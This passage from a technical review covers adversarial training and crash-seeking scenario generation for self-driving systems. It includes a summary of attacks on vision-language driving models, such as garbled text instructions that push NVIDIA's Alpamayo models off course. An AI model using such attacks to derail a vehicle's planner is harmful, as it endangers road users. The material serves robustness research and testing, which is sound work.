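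The other problem is that a predictor whose input keeps changing under attack may learn to ignore that input. Cao, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that completes a handwritten digit from its top left quarter. After training on adversarial noise, it drew digits that had little to do with the quarter it was given. A predictor with this fault would forecast typical traffic regardless of what the car in front was doing. RobustTraj therefore trains on each path in both its attacked and its original form:

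loss = L(x + δ, y) + L(x, y) + β · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

L is the usual prediction loss, and f is the network's internal description of the path. The last term penalises the network if a small change to the path changes that description a lot, and β, the penalty's weight, is 0.1. The researchers also add training paths generated with a bicycle model.

The table shows AgentFormer's average error in metres, using the best of five forecasts. The attacks could move each position by up to half a metre. The attack in the third column has no other limit, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues' attack, in the last column, also limits speed and acceleration.

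| Training | Normal paths | Attack with a position limit only | Attack with speed and acceleration limits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 2.62 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.86 |
| Random shifts and smoothing | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.72 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.14 |

Compared with the ordinarily trained predictor, RobustTraj cuts error under attack by 46% (from 5.09 to 2.73) and raises error on normal paths by 3% (from 1.86 to 1.91). Plain adversarial training raises error on normal paths far more.

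The last column matters more for real traffic because its attack is meant to keep trajectories drivable. Against this attack, RobustTraj's improvement shrinks to 18%, and the two other defences do slightly worse than no defence. When the attacker may move each position by a metre, RobustTraj's improvement is 34%.

With a planner attached, the ordinary predictor led to 10 collisions under attack and RobustTraj led to none. This result is encouraging, but 10 collisions is a small number, and the other cars again replayed their recorded paths.

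Later work has looked more at alternatives to adversarial training. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for predictors, tested four models under attack. Three lost less accuracy when trained on a large, varied dataset than when trained on a small one recorded at roundabouts. The fourth did not, so network design seems to matter as well.

Another alternative is randomized smoothing, which runs the predictor on many slightly noisy copies of a path and combines the forecasts. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies it to two established predictors and describes systematic defences for prediction as still largely unexplored. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use smoothing to certify forecasts of pedestrians' paths. For each forecast they compute a radius within which changes to the observed path provably cannot shift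 the forecast by more than a set amount, though the original forecast may still be wrong.

### Noise inside an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network has no separate predictor to harden. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first adversarial training method for such networks, and test it on UniAD and VAD. UniAD has recognisable modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion, estimating which space will be occupied, and planning.

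The training adds noise to the camera images and also to the signals that pass between modules. An attacker outside the car could not reach those signals, but the noise forces the planner to practise with bad forecasts. For UniAD, training goes like this:

1. Start with a network that has already learned to drive, and take a batch of camera images.
2. Add noise in five places: on the images, and on the links from tracking to motion forecasting, from mapping to motion forecasting, from motion forecasting to occupancy, and from motion forecasting to planning.
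3. Adjust all five sets of noise to raise the total loss of the whole network, and repeat this five times. The limit for the images is eight times the limit for each link.
4. Hold the noise fixed and update the network so that its weighted loss falls.
5. Every 100 batches, recalculate how much each module's loss counts.

Step 3 uses the total loss because the modules' losses can conflict, as a detector's label and position losses do. Training with noise aimed at each module's own loss, or at the planner's loss alone, gave weaker protection.

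Step 5 keeps the easy modules from dominating the training. For each module j, the program divides its latest loss by the one before, which gives a ratio R_j. A low ratio means that the module is improving quickly. The new weight is then:

z_j = (R_j − average R) / standard deviation of R
α_j = N · exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)
new W_j = 0.2 · old W_j + 0.8 · α_j

The sum runs over all N modules. Suppose three modules start with weights of 1 and have ratios of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Their new weights are about 0.35, 0.71 and 1.94, so the module that has stopped improving now has the largest weight. The weights that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report for UniAD vary much less, from 0.981 for mapping to 1.023 for planning. The published formula would normally produce larger differences, so their code may differ from it.

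Even this fine-tuning is slow. One pass through the data took a full day for UniAD, and the researchers made three passes.

The first test measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's over the next three seconds. Under AutoAttack, the strongest standard attack tested, hardening cut UniAD's error from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, while ordinary adversarial training left errors of 2.15 to 2.68 metres. On clean images, hardening raised the error from 1.08 to 1.28 metres.

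The trade-off looks poor for VAD, because hardening lowered its error under AutoAttack only from 1.35 to 1.24 metres but raised its error on clean images from 0.73 to 1.08 metres. The hardened VAD also did better under some attacks than on clean images, which is hard to explain. The paper's text says the method reduced VAD's error by 0.58 metres, which doesn't match the results in its table.

Distance from a recorded path is a weak measure of how well a network drives, so the closed-loop tests matter more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran both networks in CARLA and added the same precomputed noise pattern to every camera image. The driving score in the table rises as the car completes more of the route and commits fewer infractions. The other columns show how often the car succeeded at two kinds of task.

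| Network | Driving score | Overtaking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no attack | 39.42 | 12.50% | 14.54% |
| UniAD, attacked | 37.91 | 6.67% | 7.27% |
| UniAD, hardened and attacked | 38.86 | 10.32% | 27.41% |
| VAD, no attack | 37.72 | 17.50% | 14.54% |
| VAD, attacked | 25.64 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VAD, hardened and attacked | 35.39 | 16.7% | 11.8% |

If the table is right, hardening restored most of what VAD lost under attack. But the paper's text gives the hardened VAD's driving score as 26.87, which would mean it recovered almost nothing. UniAD had little to recover, since the attack lowered its score by only 1.5 points. The comparison also lacks a closed-loop score for the hardened networks without an attack, so hardening's effect on everyday driving is unknown. Both networks also drove poorly before hardening, failing most emergency braking tasks even without an attack.

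### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems also process language. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, for example by describing a hazard or recommending that the car slow down. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car to follow.

Most work on the robustness of vision-language driving models demonstrates attacks. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed the first black-box attack specifically for these models, and report that it was 13.43% more effective on average than existing methods. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses camouflage patterns instead of altered pixels, and these caused several models to give wrong driving commands. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability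 in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) study attacks that transfer from one model to another.

The text input is also a weakness. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two NVIDIA models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path. It kept the images unchanged and corrupted the text instructions with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, much as a faulty speech recogniser might.

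In closed-loop simulation on 50 recorded scenes, garbling the text instructions at every step pushed Alpamayo 1 off course in 72% of runs and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. A run counted as off course if the car strayed further from the recorded path than it did with clean text, by a set margin and for a minimum time, so these are not crash rates. The garbling was random, with no search for the worst version, so ordinary transcription errors might cause similar trouble. Correctly spelled instructions with malicious content had little effect.

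The higher figure of 89% in the paper's summary comes from open-loop tests, in which the attacker could try many versions of the text and needed only one to change Alpamayo 1's stated reasoning. In the same tests, the attacks changed its path enough to count as a success in only 34% of cases. Changes in reasoning and path were only weakly related. This makes it hard to check such a car by reading its explanations, because an explanation can stay sensible while the path goes wrong.

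The defences tested so far are mostly filters. Teymoorianfard and colleagues filtered the input text with simple rules that removed stray symbols and matched misspelled words to a short list. In open-loop tests, this cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. They note that the filter does not address altered images or adaptive attacks.

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) filters the images instead. It classifies each image as clean, patched or covered in faint noise. It greys out patches, and responds to noise by adding words to the prompt that are meant to steer the model back to the scene. On a driving model called Dolphins, the strongest noise attack lowered the average score from 45.03 to 40.86, and the defence raised it only to 41.74. The defence did better against patches, with an average gain of 3.8 points. These scores measure answers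 to questions about traffic scenes, so they don't show whether a car would drive any better.

Peng and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because it requires too much computation and reduces accuracy on clean images. A possible compromise is to harden only the part that processes images. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this by training the visual encoder against continually updated adversarial patches, which avoids retraining the much larger language model. But that work used data from robots, and a driving error can be harder to recover from than a robot arm dropping a cup.

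## The case for training planners against an opponent that causes crashes

A car can detect every vehicle around it, forecast their paths correctly and still crash, because its planner has had very little training in escaping dangerous situations. Recorded driving contains few such situations, and the nuScenes dataset, for example, contains no collisions. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, point out that near-collisions become even rarer as driving systems improve, so useful data becomes scarcer as the remaining faults get harder to find.

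Some researchers let an algorithm drive one or more of the other cars in a simulator, and reward it when the self-driving car crashes. Many also want this opponent to adapt. A planner trained repeatedly on the same few hundred cut-ins may learn to handle only those, and once it can handle them, it learns nothing more from them.

### Searching for a crash

Adaptive stress testing began as a way to test aircraft, not to train cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how it finds the likeliest ways for a prototype collision-avoidance system to allow a near miss in mid-air. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. An algorithm controls the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and learns from these rewards:

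- collision: 0
- run ends without a collision: −10,000 − 1,000 × distance from car to pedestrian
- any other step: −log(1 + M)

M measures how unusual the algorithm's latest choice is. The algorithm is penalised heavily for failing to cause a collision and less heavily for unusual choices, so it learns to cause a collision with as little odd behaviour as possible.

The amount of simulation required depends heavily on the search method. In two of three test scenes, a tree search needed hundreds of millions of simulator steps or more (1.61 billion in the worst case), while deep reinforcement learning needed a million at most. In the third scene, the two methods differed by only about a factor of two.

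That scene was also the only one that exposed a fault in the car, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. In the other two scenes, the pedestrian was to blame, and Koren and colleagues concede that such crashes give a designer nothing to fix. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) adds that the basic method tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly.

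Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, start from recorded traffic. Their program changes how a nearby vehicle accelerates and steers, then recomputes the LiDAR readings to match, so it attacks perception and prediction as well as planning. In one scene, it changed a bus's movements and the self-driving car hit a crossing pedestrian. The program maximises the sum of three costs:

L_adv = departure from the human driver's path + collisions + rule-breaking and discomfort

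AdvSim treats the driving system as a black box. A search took 75 trials and just under four minutes on a graphics processor with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. A genetic algorithm took 1,600 trials and about 80 minutes, and caused fewer crashes.

AdvSim also provides good evidence that an opponent should be tailored to the driving system it faces. One system, P3, crashed in 8.5% of the original scenes and in 32.0% of the scenes that AdvSim had altered to defeat it. In scenes altered to defeat a simpler system, P3 crashed 6.8% of the time, less often than in the originals.

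Training P3 on AdvSim's scenes cut its crash rate from 32.0% to 17.7% in adversarial scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% in the original ones. But Wang, Pun and colleagues also trained P3 further on difficult recorded scenes, with no opponent, which lowered the rates to 21.1% and 7.0%. Well-chosen real data therefore gave most of the benefit. The tests were also open-loop, meaning P3 made one five-second plan and never revised it.

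Rempe and colleagues wanted the opponents to drive more like real people. Their method, STRIVE, uses a network trained on recorded traffic to describe each vehicle's future motion with a short list of numbers. STRIVE adjusts those numbers until some vehicle hits the self-driving car, with a penalty for motion to which the network assigns a low probability. It then searches for a path that would have avoided the crash, and discards the scene if it finds none. Generating a scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

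When Rempe and colleagues tuned a rule-based planner on a mixture of ordinary and STRIVE scenes, its crash rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in the STRIVE scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary driving. The planner used the same settings for both. Adding separate settings for dangerous moments, and a small network to switch between the two, brought the ordinary crash rate back to 4.6%, with a rate of 54.3% in the STRIVE scenes. Training against an opponent can evidently make a planner worse at everyday driving if the planner is too simple to distinguish ordinary situations from dangerous ones.

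*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) used gradients to make the search more efficient. KING minimises the distance between the self-driving car and the nearest opponent, and penalises opponents for hitting each other or leaving the road. It uses a bicycle model, like the one in AdvDO, to work out how each opponent's steering and acceleration affect that distance. With a limit of 180 seconds of computing per route, KING found crashes on 82.5% of routes, compared with 68.3% for the best black-box method. On average, it needed 7.8 seconds to find crashes on half of the routes.

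Hanselmann and colleagues used a rule-based expert with perfect knowledge of the traffic to drive the same scenes safely, and trained an imitation network on the results. The original network crashed in every KING scene held back for testing, because the scenes were selected for making it crash. Further training on ordinary traffic alone lowered the crash rate to 57.1%, because the opponents followed fixed paths and a small change in the network's driving could be enough to avoid them. Adding KING's scenes to the training lowered the rate to 28.6%.

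The evidence is more convincing from a test at busy intersections, which used scenes that KING had not generated. The crash rate fell from 17.5% to 8.1% after training on both ordinary traffic and KING's scenes, but was 19.5% after training on ordinary traffic alone.

### How CAT chooses an opponent

Generating a scene can take minutes, which is tolerable for a single batch but not if the opponent must change after every practice drive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for Closed-loop Adversarial Training, designed a search fast enough to do that. Their objective is:

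max over π of min over f in F of J(π, f)

Here π is the driving policy, f is the rule that determines how the traffic around the car develops, and J is the policy's expected total reward over a drive. "Min" means that the opponent picks the traffic in which the current policy does worst, and "max" means that training looks for the policy that does best against such traffic. The order is the reverse of Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective because they measured loss, which training tries to minimize, while J measures reward.

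F is the feasible set, the traffic that the opponent may choose from. Without this limit, the opponent could drive at the car head-on at any speed, and the policy would learn to avoid crashes in traffic that doesn't exist.

The reward at each step is:

R = d − ηc

The distance d is the car's progress towards its destination during that step, c is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and η (eta) sets the size of the penalty. A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the progress it would have made afterwards.

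For this reason, Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the traffic with the lowest J is traffic that causes a crash. The opponent's task then becomes finding a plausible path that is likely to end in one. Using Bayes' rule, they split the score for each possible path into three factors:

score = P(opponent's path) × Σ [ P(car's response) × P(crash given both paths) ]

The first factor is the traffic prior, the probability that a real driver would take that path. It comes from a motion predictor trained on recorded traffic, and it is how CAT puts the feasible set F into practice. The sum runs over the ways in which the self-driving car might respond. One round of training goes like this:

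1. Pick a recorded scene at random and keep its first second unchanged.
2. Have the motion predictor propose 32 paths for one opponent over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. Look up the paths that the self-driving car took on its last five drives through this scene, and how likely its policy was to take each one.
4. Compare every opponent path with every stored path. If the two vehicles would first overlap at time step k, the crash likelihood is 0.99^k. If they would never overlap, it is 0.
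5. Compute the score of each opponent path and choose the highest.
6. Run the scene with the chosen opponent, update the policy, and store the car's new path.

Step 3 uses the car's own recent drives because a half-trained policy doesn't drive like a person, so a predictor trained on human drivers would misjudge it. The power of 0.99 in step 4 gives earlier crashes higher scores, since forecasts become less reliable further ahead. An overlap at time step 10 scores 0.90, and one at time step 50 scores 0.61.

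Suppose the predictor proposes three paths for a car in the next lane, and the collision likelihoods below already account for the self-driving car's possible responses.

| Opponent's path | Traffic prior | Collision likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays in its lane | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B: cuts in sharply | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| C: swerves straight at the car | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

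CAT chooses path B. Path C is certain to cause a crash, but real drivers almost never take it, while path A is common but mostly harmless. With training, the policy may learn to brake for cut-ins, which might lower B's collision likelihood to 0.2 and its product to 0.02. CAT would then switch to A, and the policy would train on its next weakness.

The product only ranks the paths, so if the policy learned to avoid both A and B completely, CAT would select C with a score of 0.001, however strange that path is. CAT's opponents stay plausible at that stage because the predictor rarely proposes such strange paths.

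In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, CAT took 3.3 seconds to generate a scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE. At those rates, generating scenes for 10,000 practice drives would take about nine hours with CAT and nearly 18 days with STRIVE. CAT's opponents also made a trained policy crash slightly more often, in 69% of scenes compared with 66% for STRIVE.

### Results on new scenes

Zhang, Li and colleagues took 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic, and ran them in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. They trained policies by reinforcement learning on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, first with the recorded traffic and then with opponents that CAT chose for each policy.

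The CAT paper compares its method with three alternatives. One policy trained only on the recorded traffic. Another trained against a simple program that steers the opponent onto the car's route. A third trained against opponents whose behavior was fixed before training, chosen to hit a car that drove as the human driver had in the recording.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's opponents | Route completed, CAT's opponents |
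|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Simple program | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed opponents | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both recorded and adversarial traffic. Recorded traffic is the fairer test, because the adversarial traffic uses the same kind of opponent that CAT trains against. Training against fixed opponents cut crashes in recorded traffic by less than half as much as CAT did, which supports the argument for adapting the opponent.

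The policy trained against the simple program did surprisingly well at avoiding crashes, but it completed about ten percentage points less of the route in recorded traffic than CAT's policy. A car that covers less of the route has fewer chances to crash. This is the best argument for CAT's traffic prior, which seems to have helped the policy learn to avoid crashes without becoming too cautious to make progress.

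Still, a car that crashes in 13% of nine-second scenes is far from ready for public roads. The policy was simple and sensed its surroundings with 72 simulated laser beams. Some of the crashes may have happened because vehicles in recorded traffic can't brake for a car that drives differently from the original human. The experiment shows that the method can improve a weak driver, but not how much it would improve a good one.

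### Working backwards from the crash

CAT can only choose from the paths its predictor proposes, and it tends to pick the same one. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAT produced essentially the same opponent path in all six runs on each scene. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that STRIVE and KING favour certain kinds of accident. The generator it presents lets the user specify the type of collision and how soon it happens.

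Adv-BMT produces varied crashes by choosing the collision first. It picks a moment on the self-driving car's path and a random angle and speed of impact, and places a new vehicle there. A network trained to predict traffic both forwards and backwards in time then generates a path the vehicle could have taken to get there. Because Adv-BMT adds a vehicle instead of redirecting one from the recording, it can create many different crashes in a single scene.

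Simple rules then reject implausible opponents, such as vehicles that mostly sit and wait for the car. The rules also cap the curvature of a path at 0.8, but this still allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, far tighter than an ordinary car can manage. In a comparison where every method had to redirect an existing vehicle, Adv-BMT's opponents hit the self-driving car every time, while CAT's did so in 47% of cases. However, Adv-BMT's opponents also hit some other vehicle more often, in 39% of cases compared with 27% for CAT.

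Once trained, Adv-BMT takes about a second per scene, much like CAT. Training its network took roughly 500 hours on eight graphics processors.

Liu and colleagues tested the scenes by training policies in MetaDrive on 500 Waymo scenes, with one added crash scene for each. In their open-loop version, the generator made all the crash scenes in advance from the recorded drives. In the closed-loop version, it kept making new ones from the policy's latest drives. The table shows how often the trained policies crashed in 100 new scenes of each kind, averaged over eight training runs. SEAL, another scene generator, gives its opponents human-like driving skills.

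| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, Adv-BMT's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 14% | 30% |
| STRIVE, open loop | 13% | 29% |
| SEAL, open loop | 12% | 31% |
| CAT, open loop | 14% | 29% |
| Adv-BMT, open loop | 11% | 25% |
| CAT, closed loop | 10% | 22% |
| Adv-BMT, closed loop | 9% | 22% |

According to the paper's summary, Adv-BMT reduces collisions by 20% compared with previous work. That roughly matches its open-loop advantage over CAT in recorded traffic, but its advantage over SEAL is only one percentage point. When both generators adapted to the policy, the policies trained with Adv-BMT and CAT crashed almost equally often, although Adv-BMT's policy incurred lower total penalties in recorded traffic.

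Whether the opponents adapted at all made the most difference. Training on CAT's scenes did not reduce crashes in recorded traffic when Liu and colleagues generated the scenes in advance, but it cut the crash rate from 14% to 10% when CAT kept updating them. Variety seems to help mainly when the opponents can't adapt.

### What a single opponent leaves out

CAT allows only one vehicle per scene to attack, and moves the others just enough to keep them from hitting each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues justify this by noting that most accidents involve two road users. But this limit rules out situations where two vehicles create the danger together, for example when the car ahead brakes while another blocks the only lane the self-driving car could escape into.

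Adding more opponents may not improve training. When Wang, Pun and colleagues let AdvSim control two vehicles instead of one, P3's crash rate rose only from 32.0% to 33.5%, and with five vehicles it fell to 26.9%. They suspect that plausible attacks are harder to find when several vehicles have to move together. However, the extra vehicles pushed P3's plans further from the human driver's path and made its forecasts worse.

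CAT also assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the self-driving car, even though the car's path depends on the opponent's. The opponent follows its chosen path throughout a drive, so it never gives way or changes its attack when the car dodges. In real traffic, two drivers merging into one lane watch each other, and one usually gives way. A policy trained against opponents that never give way might learn to yield to everyone, though the route completion figures show no sign of this.

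Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, avoid the one-way assumption by giving the opponent its own driving policy, which reacts to what its camera shows. They trained this opponent against already trained driving policies, then retrained those policies against it, and report fewer collisions and fewer cars leaving the road. But the opponent often learned to drive off the road while crossing an intersection, which confuses the other cars' vision and is hardly typical of dangerous drivers. The opponent also stayed the same during retraining, so the policies faced only one attacker.

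*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the attacker and training the driver so that neither overfits to a fixed opponent, but its experiments centre on a single left turn at one intersection. CAT, Adv-BMT and most similar work use only vehicles as opponents, not pedestrians or cyclists.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a method called ADV-0, adds the objection that opponents like CAT's look only for collisions, while the driver's reward also covers other things. In CAT's own settings, for example, the simulator deducts 1 point when the car hits another vehicle and 10 points when it leaves the road, so the opponent never tries to cause the mistake with the largest penalty.

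ADV-0's opponent tries to lower the driver's whole reward instead. It draws a path Y from a list of candidates with a probability proportional to:

exp(−J(π, Y) / τ)

J(π, Y) is the driver's expected total reward if the opponent takes path Y, and τ (tau) controls how strongly the opponent's choice is weighted toward paths that give the driver less reward. If τ is 2 and two paths would give the driver rewards of 10 and 6, the opponent is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to take the second. A very small τ makes the opponent pick the most harmful path almost every time, while a larger τ keeps its choices more varied.

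ADV-0 also changes which paths the opponent can choose from. CAT adapts its choice among the predictor's proposals but never changes the predictor, so an improving policy may be left with weaknesses that only very unusual driving would expose. ADV-0 keeps training its path generator on pairs of paths to prefer the one that is worse for the current policy, while a penalty keeps the generator close to ordinary traffic. The penalty matters because a stronger opponent doesn't always improve training. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Attacks to Curricula* that crashes no driver could have avoided make the training worse.

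## The case for realistic and avoidable danger

A driving policy learns by comparing the results of different actions, so a crash that no action could have prevented doesn't help it learn which action is better. Suppose a car can either brake or swerve. If another vehicle will hit it either way, both actions earn the same penalty and training favours neither. If swerving would avoid the crash, it earns a higher reward than braking, and the policy can learn to swerve.

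Mei and colleagues think unavoidable crashes make training worse because the policy keeps losing reward whatever it does. The policy may become overly cautious, or its training may collapse. A car could still learn from these crashes to hit things at a lower speed, but only if the reward depends on severity, and CAT's reward deducts the same amount for every collision.

Researchers who make this case also use simulated danger to measure safety, and they want the result to reflect how often such danger occurs on real roads.

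### Why ordinary driving is a slow test

The underlying problem is that safety-critical events are rare and scattered through an enormous range of possible traffic situations. Liu and Feng (2024) name this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

Waymo's record shows how rare crashes are. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or one every 780,000 miles. That is enough data to compare a fleet with human drivers, but it doesn't help an engineer find out within days whether a software update has made the car worse at merging.

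Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, estimate that validating a car in ordinary traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Developers would have to repeat much of this driving for each new version.

### Weighting crashes by how often they would happen

A simulator can make dangerous manoeuvres far more common than they are in real traffic, as long as someone corrects for this afterwards. The standard correction is importance sampling:

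crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ A_i · W_i, where W_i = P_i / q_i

Here n is the number of simulated runs, and A_i is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. P_i is the probability of that run's traffic on real roads, and q_i is its probability in the simulator. The weight W_i reduces the contribution of any crash that the simulator made more common than it would be on real roads.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 natural runs, but the simulator includes it in 1 of 10. Each simulated run with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If 1,000 simulated runs produce 20 crashes, all after such cut-ins, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 2 per 100,000 natural runs. It would take about a million natural runs to see 20 of these crashes.

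The method is fragile if crashes also happen in situations that the simulator doesn't oversample. Each run without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If one of those runs also ends in a crash, it counts the same as 1,100 cut-in crashes, and the estimate jumps from 2 to 113 per 100,000. If the simulator never produces some dangerous manoeuvre, the estimate will leave out the crashes that manoeuvre causes, however many runs there are.

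Weights also become extreme when the simulator changes the probabilities of manoeuvres too often. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre that every vehicle makes, so changing the probabilities by a factor of only 1.1 at 100 moments can change the weight by a factor of nearly 14,000. A few runs with huge weights would then determine the result.

The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, which Feng and other researchers introduced in 2021, deals with this by interfering rarely. The surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that selected vehicles make adversarial moves at selected moments. For all other vehicles and moments, the ratio stays at or near 1. But the 2021 version used hand-written rules to choose those moments, which restricted it to short stretches of road and limited periods.

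### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network that learns when to interfere. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost everything that happens on a road is irrelevant to crashes. In one of their simulated crashes, a car cut in and forced the self-driving car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and hit it. The simulator makes a decision every tenth of a second, so 28 uninformative steps separated the two moves that led to the crash.

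Dense reinforcement learning removes such steps. At each step, a program calculates a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. If there is no appreciable risk, the program treats the step as non-critical and drops it from the training data. It then joins the critical steps on either side, so credit for the eventual crash passes directly from one to the other. It also drops runs that have no critical steps. Feng, Sun and colleagues prove that this makes the training signal much less noisy without changing its average.

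They first tested the idea on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the self-driving car and earned 20 points for making it crash. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

For measuring safety, causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal. The network instead earns the following reward at the end of each run:

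reward = −A · W · W_b

A is again 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. W is the run's weight under the behaviour the network is learning, and W_b is its weight under the fixed behaviour that collects the training data. A run without a crash gets a reward of zero. The penalty for a crash is small if its weights are small, which happens when the simulator has made that kind of crash much more common than it is on real roads. The network therefore learns to spread its interference over the manoeuvres that contribute most to the real crash rate.

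A test that produces more crashes does not necessarily measure the crash rate more accurately. When the researchers let the network collect data with its own changing behaviour instead of a fixed one, crashes became increasingly frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate.

The table shows how many tests are needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%. The natural-traffic figures for the two tracks must be calculations, because nobody ran 20 million tests with a real car.

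| Setting | Natural traffic | Learned adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, Mcity urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the adversarial traffic as in natural traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100 because the crashes carried unequal weights. By the paper's figures, reaching the same precision took 30 crashes in natural traffic and about 290 in the adversarial traffic.

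Feng, Sun and colleagues also checked the weighted results against 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic. The rates of different crash types and the distributions of impact speed and of near misses all agreed within the precision of the tests. This is strong evidence that the weighting works when the model of natural traffic is accurate.

The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, with virtual vehicles around it, so they tested the car's decisions more than its sensors' ability to detect real traffic. The method also covers only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. Weather and other conditions would need their own data.

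The estimates depend heavily on the traffic model. If the example's dangerous cut-in happens in 1 in 5,000 runs instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation with the same model won't reveal the mistake. Frequencies can also change. Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) point out in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance of Highly Automated Vehicles* that natural traffic increasingly includes automated cars from several manufacturers, which don't drive like the people in older recordings.

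Designers usually prepare the adversarial traffic with a stand-in model of the car. If the car under test has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, it will crash in runs that were expected to be harmless, and a few of these crashes will dominate the estimate. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this problem by concentrating learning on the critical situations where the stand-in and the car under test differ most.

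### Learning from near misses

Researchers first used dense learning to test cars. *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) applies it to training the driving policy itself.

Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity test facility, calls the stagnation in the title the seesaw problem. Engineers find a fault and train the car on variations of it, and then another side of the same fault or a completely new one appears. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes the usual response as adding more crash data, which shows the network only what not to do. The new method trains on both crashes and near misses. Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulation, and each one includes a successful escape, so the danger was avoidable.

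*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) also provides a statistical argument, showing mathematically that learning crash probabilities from crashes alone is inefficient because crashes are rare and partly a matter of chance. Adding near misses with a high estimated probability of a crash gives more precise estimates from the same amount of crash data. However, a model estimates that probability, so the benefit depends on how accurately the model identifies near misses that almost became crashes.

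An earlier proposal, *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), made near misses the opponent's goal. The opponent and the self-driving car take turns training. The design borrows an idea from educational psychology, that people learn well with a slightly more capable partner, so the opponent should be only slightly better than the car.

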